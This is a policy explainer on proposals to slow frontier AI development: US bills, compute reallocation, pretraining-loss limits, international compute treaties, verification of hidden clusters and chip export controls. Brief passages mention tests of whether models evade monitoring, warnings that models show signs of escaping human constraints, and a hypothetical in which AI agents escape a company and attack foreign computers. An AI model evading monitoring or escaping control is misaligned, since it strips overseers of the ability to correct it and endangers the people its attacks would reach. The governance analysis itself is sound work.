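Members of Congress wanted to go further. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what they add:

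| Proposal | Main differences |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

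Only the SAFE AI Act would give the state the power that Amodei's argument depends on. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not start until the middle of 2028, after the period Amodei worried about. The regulator would also be part of the department that licenses chip exports and promotes American AI abroad, so the same officials might have to weigh a slowdown against sales.

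As of 4 December, none of the three was law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), a post on the conservative site National Review, describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. Amodei had asked for stricter terms than the industry usually does. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting a federal law to be mainly a floor that states may exceed, and as opposing any weakening of companies' existing liability for harm.

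### Moving compute from research to customers

Any limit on the pace of AI development needs a measurable quantity, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests the share of a company's chips used for research. A developer would keep its data centres but use fewer of the chips to build better models and more to serve customers.

The company would first log everything its chips do. Each entry would record the chip-hours a job used, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log would also link to the code and data, and to any further jobs or AI agents the job started. When a model answers users, the log would record which model it was, how much text it processed, and whether the results feed back into training. It would also include the conversation, unless the customer has an agreement that the company will not store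 it.

The company then converts the chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and sorts the jobs. "Capabilities" work is anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also helps safety. It covers experiments with algorithms, data preparation, training, and internal use of models for any of these. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that is not pacing uses 66% of its compute for capabilities work and about a fifth for serving customers. With pacing, the shares become 20% and 51%. For a company with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, this would move 230,000 of them out of capabilities work.

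Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the shares, its methods, its conversion rates between chips and its estimated error. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities, sampled at random in proportion to their compute. An outside auditor would check the whole disclosure. If a tenth of the compute in that class were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one false entry. If a fiftieth were mislabelled, the chance would be 45% in any one report but about 95% over five reports. The auditor would still have to recognise the false entry.

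Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company under pressure could rent chips and leave them out of the log, or describe capabilities research as something else. With stronger auditing, they estimate an error of about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported 20% might be using 26%, nearly a third more than it reported but still far below 66%.

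The effect this would have on a company's speed is less certain than the amount of compute it would move. If progress were proportional to research compute, cutting that compute's share from 66% to 20% would slow progress to 30% of its previous speed and use up 8.4 months of lead in a year. But researchers would drop their least promising experiments first, so progress would slow by less. If progress followed the square root of compute, it would slow to 55% of its previous speed and use up 5.4 months of lead in a year.

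A government concerned with national security should find this arrangement easier to accept than most ways of slowing down, because the chips stay in the country and the company could return them to research within days if China began to catch up. This also makes the arrangement weaker as a safety measure, since a company that broke the agreement could speed up just as quickly. Customers would get more computing power in the meantime, so the arrangement would look less like an ordinary cartel, although antitrust law also protects competition in research.

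Part of the method is already in use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three measures the company wants to make public: how compute is allocated, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. It also gives a snapshot of the company's own figures.

### Limits on how well a model predicts text

Five days after Dean and Larsen, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The model assigns a probability p to each actual next token in a text it has not seen, and the loss is the average of −ln p. A loss of 0.90 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.70 to about 50%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

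OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on text drawn from its own code. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" to appear as the loss fell to between 0.70 and 0.68. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's main proposal that developers should agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The milestone might be a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

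This limit would control results instead of resources, so better training methods could not undermine it as they undermine a compute threshold. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR staff member who called it a much better direction than compute alone for that reason. But the limit would require quick decisions. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Models would have taken eleven months to go from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate, but would take less than seven weeks at the new one.

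Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the data, but used OpenAI's own models to show that loss can fail to reflect most of the progress that matters. According to Faisal's figures, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

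Kaplan also worried that companies under such a limit would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and could spend the waiting time inventing better training methods (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). The same objection applies to Anthropic's six-week delay, which also held back only pretraining.

Comparing companies is another problem, though an easier one to solve. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their average losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71, so the second looks much closer to the limit. An auditor could avoid this by testing every model on the same text and dividing its total loss by the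 number of characters.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a company could cheat by making a capable model score badly on the measured loss. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its measured loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any word containing Z. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. They also expect companies to store up better methods during the pause, so progress would jump if the limit were lifted or broken, or if someone stole the methods.

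They still support a loss limit as a first standard that companies could improve. They prefer compute reallocation, which Larsen helped to design, though they admit it has a similar flaw, since stored-up compute can also produce a jump. But reallocation slows the search for better methods, including work on reinforcement learning, while a loss limit restricts only one product of that search.

Kaplan's alternative has three measures: a capability score for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These track the actual dangers more closely than chip-hours do, but they are harder to define in a contract or a law. The first two, like any capability test, also can't be used until a model has been built. A workable limit would probably combine these measures with compute accounts, which show what a company is about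 to build.

### Distrust of the companies

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting him write the rules, because Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and each of Amodei's proposals would benefit it. Karpf also rejects the comparison with bank supervisors, because the government places them inside banks and can impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators without that backing will either earn much less than the people they check and want jobs at the company, or earn as much and depend on the company's money. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron's fraud came to light.

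METR's experience at Anthropic supports part of this criticism. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers, which may well be true and would be a good safety reason to withhold it. But a company with no interest in safety would also want to hide such material from competitors, and outside readers can't tell which motive was behind the decision. A government evaluator with full access and a duty of secrecy would reduce this problem, which is one argument for the SAFE AI Act.

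### Losing to China, or stopping altogether

People who fear losing to China can point out that the size of the US lead is uncertain. Estimates rely largely on the models that companies choose to release, and either country may have better ones in private. If American companies plan for a six-month lead and run at half speed for a year, they end level with China. If the true lead was three months, they end three months behind, with no lead left that would let them be cautious. Keeping part of the lead in reserve protects against this mistake, but when the lead is this short, it also means giving up much of the slowdown.

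Amodei shares the fear and proposes combining a limited slowdown with stricter chip controls. This combination may speed the rival up as well as slow it down. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that it was contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. Shultz makes a similar complaint and adds that Amodei implied without evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. Smith, who is more worried about China, concludes that the Chinese must become properly frightened of AI too.

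Others think the slowdown is far too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the American lead is nowhere near long enough to allow that. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then push hard for an international agreement. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

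Stopping completely uses up a lead twice as fast as developing at half speed. With a six-month lead, the United States could stop for six months before China caught up, so Lifland's plan depends on reaching a deal within about that time. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. This is close to Amodei's rule, but Lifland would apply it only after offering to stop, when much of the lead would already be gone.

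## Proposals for an international limit on compute

A country that slows down alone can do so only while its lead lasts. If its rivals accepted the same limit, its lead would matter much less, and the slowdown could last as long as the safety work required. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to draft such an agreement, borrowing principles from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Three later proposals cover in more detail how to count chips and respond to cheating.

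### A ban above 10^24 operations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, has written a full treaty text to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task. MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose waiting until someone knows how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

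The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer would have to open its code and data to inspection. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would check that the code used only techniques from an approved list, and both would have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and many had public weights, so the draft would let people keep using these models but limit any further training to 10^23 operations.

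Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility and send an international technical body a register of the chips. The country would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving a chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would have anything to declare. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size could reach 10^22 operations in a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

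Companies could keep their data centres and continue to serve customers with existing models. Inspectors would watch the chips with cameras and power meters, and rerun some declared jobs to see whether the results matched. They could also require chips to be connected by slow cables, which are good enough for running a model but not for training a large one. If the technical body still could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

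The United States and China would govern the agreement through a council on which each had a veto. In an emergency the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. The veto is a weakness because a fixed limit restrains less every year, so a government that wanted a looser limit could get it by refusing to approve updates.

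Member countries would use their own intelligence services, rewards and protection for whistleblowers, and short-notice inspections to look for hidden projects. They would respond to a violation first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could eventually disable the data centre. Chips would be gathered in known places partly to make disabling them easier. Members would refuse AI chips to countries outside the agreement, and could also act against those countries if they tried to build superintelligence.

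The draft would also restrict research, and here it goes much further than other compute proposals. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone provided about two years' worth of such progress. They would therefore prohibit or closely supervise work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, improves AI chips, or lets developers train one model across many small sites. Medical AI, self-driving cars and other specialised uses would be exempt.

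Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could do the restricted research. American and Chinese officials would interview some of them and track where they worked. The draft cites American nuclear law, which since 1946 has treated information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. But an inspector is much less likely to find a new training method on someone's laptop than to find 10,000 chips, which need a large supply of electricity. Scher and colleagues call the prospect of restricting research unexciting but necessary. They also accept that the agreement would end the American lead and give governments powers that they could abuse.

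### Plan A and its moving ceiling

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a very different plan. *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this plan but doesn't predict that it will happen.

According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the two countries would declare their compute, pause new training, and resume it under rules that make research public. The limit would then be a ceiling on capability, which both governments would raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts and spend up to a decade using it to work out how to make smarter AI safe. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the plan, says it doesn't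 stop sooner and for longer because a longer pause makes the agreement more likely to collapse and gives hidden projects more time to succeed. The START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow held for a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

Officials would find the chips by following the sales records of Nvidia and TSMC and looking for buildings that use as much electricity as a town. They could locate 98.5% of existing chips, by the project's estimate. Owners would move these to audited sites, and auditors in the chip factories would make sure new chips went there too. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

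Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast (*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*) that he would not rely on official auditors alone. If auditors came once a month, a company could do as it liked between visits, and it might pass off dangerous training as harmless safety research. Plan A would make companies publish logs of their research as it happens, so that rival firms and foreign governments could spot violations. Customers' conversations and model weights would stay private.

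Under Kokotajlo's proposal, each country could destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement broke down. He suggests using chips that stop working unless the rival country keeps sending them a code. As a cruder alternative, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where each could seize the other's without attacking the other's home territory. He wants this safeguard because compute would keep growing during the slowdown, so two countries that were a year from superintelligence when they signed might be only a month away a few years later.

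The safeguard covers only part of that danger. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that companies would also publish training methods that the governments then judged too dangerous to use. Nobody could withdraw these methods once they were published, even if a kill switch disabled the chips. A country that broke the agreement could apply all of them at once and might have superintelligence within a week.

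Other critics doubt that the two governments could run the system. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how to monitor and destroy compute but says little about how to settle a dispute before either side resorts to destroying it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that the project's own assessment lists essential monitoring work that is late or has not begun. He also disputes the claim that the agreement would need no trust, since each side would still depend on the other's first declaration and on the honesty of inspectors. The project itself puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks the plan would still carry about a 15% risk of total catastrophe.

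### A pause button without a fixed number

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) concentrates on how governments could stop training runs above whatever limit they chose. It mentions 10^25 operations as a figure that regulatory proposals often use. An expert panel would revise the limit, guided by broad capability tests. For example, if a new model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations matched the best older ones, which took 10^25, the panel might lower the limit to 4 × 10^24. This only works if the developer reveals the result, and by then at least one organisation already has the more efficient method.

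A global registry would record each chip at the factory and every later change of owner, and sellers would have to check who their customers were. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the system to taxation. Just as an employer withholds payroll tax before the worker can spend the money, a chip could stop working after a set number of operations or without a valid licence. Auditors would look for evasion afterwards, and regulators could fine offenders or seize their chips.

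Ansari acknowledges that some of this hardware is not ready, and cites estimates that such controls would not be widespread before the 2030s. A pause in the next few years would therefore have to do without the part of the proposal that resembles payroll tax and rely on the registry, inspections and penalties. These are close to MIRI's scheme because the paper's eleven mechanisms come mainly from earlier work by MIRI researchers.

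### How many chips a secret project would need

Checking declared chips is easier than showing that nobody has a large cluster elsewhere. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start the checks immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed.

An H100 running at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days. A secret run of 10^26 operations would therefore need about 29,000 H100s for that long. As training methods improve, the same capability requires fewer chips. The table compares the sixfold yearly improvement estimated in late 2025 with the threefold rate that MIRI's researchers use.

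| Years from now | H100s needed (sixfold) | H100s needed (threefold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 4,800 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 130 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 22 | 360 |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. At the sixfold rate, a copy of today's 10^26 run would need fewer than 10,000 chips after seven months and fewer than 1,000 after 23 months. At the threefold rate, this would take about one year and three years. Electricity use would also fall. Not counting cooling, 29,000 H100s draw about 37 megawatts, while 800 draw one megawatt, which an ordinary factory might use.

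A government willing to let the run take a year would need only 7,900 chips today. A government could also try to split the work among clusters too small to declare. After two years at the sixfold rate, fifty clusters of 16 H100s would have enough computing power, although connecting them over the ordinary internet would slow the work. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research into training across separate sites.

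Aarne and Petrie worry less about small amounts of unregistered compute, because they expect the most powerful models, and so most of the danger, to remain in large clusters. They want governments to monitor the thresholds and renegotiate them. This approach is reasonable while the most powerful legal models keep improving, but under a strict cap they don't, so a model trained on a hidden cluster only has to surpass a fixed level of capability.

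MIRI's limit has already lost much of its safety margin. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 operations because it was slightly below the training compute of models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took 3 × 10^24. If training efficiency has improved sixfold a year since then, a developer in December 2026 can achieve as much with 10^24 operations as with about 10^25 in August 2025. At the threefold rate, the equivalent is about 4 × 10^24. Under either estimate, a model trained within the limit could now be better than DeepSeek-V3.

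### The argument over Anthropic's disclosure

On 5 December 2026, the day after Anthropic disclosed that most of its models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations, backslashN posted that the news was "really bad" for most proposed agreements that depend on verifying compute. Plan A lets researchers publish better training methods because, in theory, every cluster large enough to exploit them is monitored. If a frontier model needs much less compute than Plan A assumes, an unmonitored cluster may already be large enough, or may soon be. backslashN ended the post hoping that this was a misunderstanding.

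Vladimir_Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. By his estimates, matching Anthropic's best models would still take 10^26 operations or more, even with the new methods of 2026. He guesses that the company's next large model, which it has delayed until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27. A 100-day run of that size would need 430,000 H100s, far too many to hide. If serious danger begins only with that model, the fifteenfold increase in compute gives inspectors only about 18 more months at the sixfold rate.

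A third commenter, 2001zhaozhao, drew the narrower conclusion that covert projects are easier than Plan A assumed, so the pause cannot last as long. The disclosure suggests that frontier models need less compute and that better algorithms are easier to find, and Plan A would require everyone to share those algorithms.

The disclosure weakens MIRI's draft more than Plan A. MIRI wants nobody to train above a fixed level, so its draft depends on the absolute number of chips outside the system. Plan A can tolerate a sizeable secret project as long as the open ones stay well ahead. Its scenario gives a covert Chinese project the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10^26 operations in six days. But in that scenario the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s in 2029, and roughly half are used for AI research. Plan A estimates that the covert project, with a two-hundredth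 of the research compute, would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

Kokotajlo also responds to people who think a secret project could reach superintelligence much faster. If 500,000 chips were enough to get there in two years, he argues, the open projects could do it in a few months with all of their chips, and the present race would be even more dangerous than he believes. This is a good argument for preferring an agreement to a race, but a weaker one for expecting the pause in the mid-2030s to hold, because the secret project could continue while the open projects were paused.

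People who accept this problem disagree about the remedy. One commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted heavy penalties for sharing machine learning discoveries, which would bring Plan A much closer to MIRI's draft. One of the plan's authors was open to the idea but worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The first commenter also suggested that American and Chinese officials sit in each other's laboratories. Another participant asked what would happen if someone then found an extremely efficient method. Both governments would have it, and each could use it secretly.

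Limiting the supply of chips might be simpler. One commenter in the same discussion proposed letting research continue while heavily restricting the world's compute, which might gain 15 to 30 years. Fewer chips would slow the experiments that produce better algorithms and leave less hardware to exploit if the agreement failed. A member of the Plan A team, in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026), thinks a crude slowdown is probably better than none but could use up political support and leave the world with more chips for a later race. A cap on chip production would reduce the second risk. MIRI's draft includes such a cap as an option, though it would cost chipmakers more than any rule they have fought so far.

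### Whether export controls help an agreement

Export controls can limit how many countries need to sign an agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but others continued, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. If ten countries had their own frontier clusters, ten governments would have to agree, and inspectors would have far more places to search.

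The controls also give Washington something to offer. Under MIRI's draft, sales of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval, so China would be able to buy chips almost routinely instead of bargaining over each H200 licence. Sales to outsiders would have a presumption of denial. The draft is stricter about sales of chipmaking machines, which would need the consent of both governments, because a factory can keep making chips for years after its government has left the agreement.

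Kokotajlo sees another way a compute advantage could lead China to negotiate. He thinks Chinese leaders now believe that waiting favors them. If they came to believe that American compute would keep them behind until superintelligence arrived, they would find an enforced draw much more attractive. Yet he told his interviewer that the export controls had probably made cooperation less likely.

Kokotajlo would either enforce the export controls properly or repeal them. Resentment over the controls is part of his reason, but he thinks two adversaries can still make a bargain, and he is more concerned about smuggling. Even if both governments sincerely wanted an agreement, the Chinese government might have lost track of chips that companies bought on the black market. It couldn't account for those chips, and American officials would suspect that it had put them in a secret project.

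If smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, a figure from Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling, Beijing would have to find more than 95% of them before it could rule out a secret 100-day run of 10^26 operations. After two years at the sixfold rate, it could miss only about one in 800. CSIS describes a Chinese government programme, begun in 2022, that pools computing capacity across the country like an electrical grid and aims to put 60% of it in designated hubs. The programme would help Beijing count lawful chips, but owners of smuggled chips have little reason to join.

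Controls also push China to make its own chips, which weakens the case for the controls. The offer to lift them loses value as Chinese chips improve, and inspectors have to watch a second supply chain. Scher and colleagues consider production fairly easy to monitor because so few companies are involved, and they think China's growing industry does not change that yet. If it came to rival TSMC, an agreement would depend on having inspectors inside Chinese factories that American controls had helped to create.

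*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, a Chatham House comment of April 2026, raises another objection. If hardware controls alone cannot stop Chinese AI, as the comment suggests, China has less reason to make concessions to end them. Beijing limited its companies' purchases of H200s that year even after Washington had agreed to sell them, so it will not give up much for permission to buy them. It might give up more for the newest chips and the best chipmaking machines, which Washington still withholds.

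Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes keeping export controls out of the safety talks. It suggests starting with narrow risks that both sides can treat as technical problems, and leaving red lines until they have built some trust. This protects the talks from the dispute over chips, and is probably the best way to begin. But talks that exclude export controls can't reach a limit on compute, because a government that agreed to one would immediately want to know how many chips it could buy and who would make them.

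The United States has hardly tested whether its chip export controls give it leverage over AI safety. It has traded access to chips for magnets and revenue without asking for safety measures. An offer to sell China better chips for declared, inspected data centres would show whether the Chinese government values the chips enough to accept inspectors. China would be entitled to ask to inspect American data centres in return.

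### What Washington and Beijing have done

Trump and Xi opened the way to talks between their governments on AI safety at their May 2026 summit in Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts this among the summit's most important results, but notes that only Beijing announced it as a formal outcome. Washington had published no matching statement when the article appeared, so the two governments had no shared description of the talks' purpose.

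Asia Society expects bureaucracy to be as much of an obstacle as distrust. The leaders' support creates "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds, settle disputes between economic and security departments, and approve the next step. The problem is worse in the United States, where much of the senior staff changes with each administration. An agreement like MIRI's would need the same agencies to approve individual training runs within weeks, and to keep doing so for decades.

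American pressure on China's chip supply continued around the summit. Fudan University notes that a House committee advanced a bill to align allied controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. On 14 May, while the two presidents were meeting, Anthropic published its paper calling for tighter chip controls. A Chinese official who already suspected that Americans wanted safety rules mainly for China would have had little reason to change his mind that week.

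Trump and Xi met again in September, which led to a hotline for AI incidents. A hotline could be valuable if AI agents escaped from a company in one country and attacked computers in the other, since the victim might otherwise mistake this for a deliberate attack by the other state. But a hotline is used after something has gone wrong, and it doesn't restrict the training of new models.

Two months later, an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, gave the clearest sign yet that someone in Beijing worries about losing control of AI. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at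 the Carnegie Endowment, thinks no outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk. In July, Kokotajlo had still thought the Chinese leadership probably did not take the danger very seriously.

The essay is evidence of what the party is willing to have its officials read, but it does not commit the government to anything. A country that fears losing control of AI has a reason to want limits on both its rivals and itself.

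Neither the dialogue nor the hotline limits anyone's compute. American officials did write a limit into a US rule, the short-lived Diffusion Framework. It would have required approved companies to get permission before using more than 10^26 operations to train a model in countries such as India or the UAE, but it set no such limit for the United States.

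## The 2026 defence bill and the coalition behind chip controls

Presidents have imposed, loosened and repealed America's AI chip controls without a vote in Congress. By early December 2026, Congress was close to writing some of those controls into law. Its leaders planned to add three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets military policy and authorises military spending. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the plan the last approval it needed. Negotiators had not yet published the final text, so they could still change or drop the measures.

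According to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026), most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has happened through the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, and a measure included in it needs no separate vote. This year's bill is more contested than the chip measures. The House passed its version in July by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), and Senate Democrats at first refused to debate the Senate version because of its cost and the war with Iran. But Trump wants the money, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), thinks he will have to sign the bill with almost anything in it.

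### What the three bills would do

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwells to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block a licence for weaker chips such as the H200. According to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), the Commerce Department would also have to certify that a sale would not reduce American supply or let unauthorised users reach the chips remotely.

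Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, traces the 30-day procedure to the law on arms sales, which has worked this way since 1976. To stop a sale, both chambers must pass a resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding the veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions, and none has blocked a sale. Congress has more influence through an informal custom, in which the State Department shows committees a planned sale in confidence weeks before the 30-day procedure starts and generally holds it back if a senior member objects. Khawam is unsure whether that custom can develop for chips under an administration that opposes the law.

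The ban on Blackwells would restrict the president more. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in January allowed no waiver, even in an emergency. It also barred licences for any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that roughly matched or exceeded the H200, to address Nvidia's habit of designing new chips just below the limits.

By July senators had shortened the ban from two years to 18 months, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news report that the senator's office republished. If Trump signs the bill in late December and the ban starts then, it will end in late June 2028, almost seven months before he leaves office. A two-year ban would have left him less than a month to sell the chips.

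The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) covers the machines that make chips. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their controls with American ones. If they made no progress, the Commerce Department would use the foreign direct product rule to apply its own rules to their companies' machines, according to Representative Maggie Goodlander's office in *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. The act would mainly affect Japan's Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASML, which expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. Negotiators softened the act's servicing rules, so ASML could still maintain restricted machines in China with Washington's permission.

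The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips. Before Congress acted, Nvidia announced on 30 November that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring software it had introduced as a voluntary tool a year earlier.

### How the GAIN AI Act lost in 2025

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who leads the AI Overwatch Act in the Senate, had proposed a milder bill the year before. His GAIN AI Act would have given American companies the right to buy advanced chips before chipmakers could export them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It passed the Senate, but Khawam reports that negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

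Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said he wanted American companies to have "the best and the most and first", but he opposed a proposed law that would require this. Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting* reports that he was relieved to hear lawmakers had dropped it. He also met privately with Republican senators that week. Most of them would not discuss the meeting, but Fortune (2025) quotes Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who called it "a very healthy discussion to have". Few Republicans were willing to oppose their own president. Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025) had found that autumn that members who favoured a hard line on China kept raising concerns but mostly did not challenge Trump's chip deals.

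Banks still got part of what he wanted. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales adopted the GAIN AI Act's main principle by protecting American buyers from delays, though the administration can change that rule at any time.

Congress soon pushed back against the H200 sales. Six weeks after Trump announced them, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2. By mid-July, senators had put all three chip bills into their version of the defence bill. In September, Nvidia and AMD were still lobbying the administration to remove or weaken the provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

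In November Congress began investigating whether Chinese intelligence had influenced Huang. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, called Huang one of the strongest opponents of export controls and said the affair "shines a whole new light on that discussion" (Mollenkamp, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*, 2026). The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said the same day that there was a growing consensus on limiting chip exports (CNA, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026).

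The scandal probably helped win over the last doubters. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a report that Scott first signalled his support on 3 December. But the bills had entered the Senate's defence bill four months before the scandal, so the scandal does not explain most of their support.

### What the backers say they want

The sponsors talk mostly about winning. *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) quotes Banks saying "We are in an AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party" and predicting that the winner will decide who has military superiority. Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican behind the Chip Security Act, wants America to keep "our edge in the AI race". Brian Mast, who introduced the AI Overwatch Act in the House, told an audience in June that "America is the superhero in this fight, and China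 is the supervillain", according to *JUST IN* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Mast assumes that China's armed forces will be able to use any computing power sold to Chinese companies.

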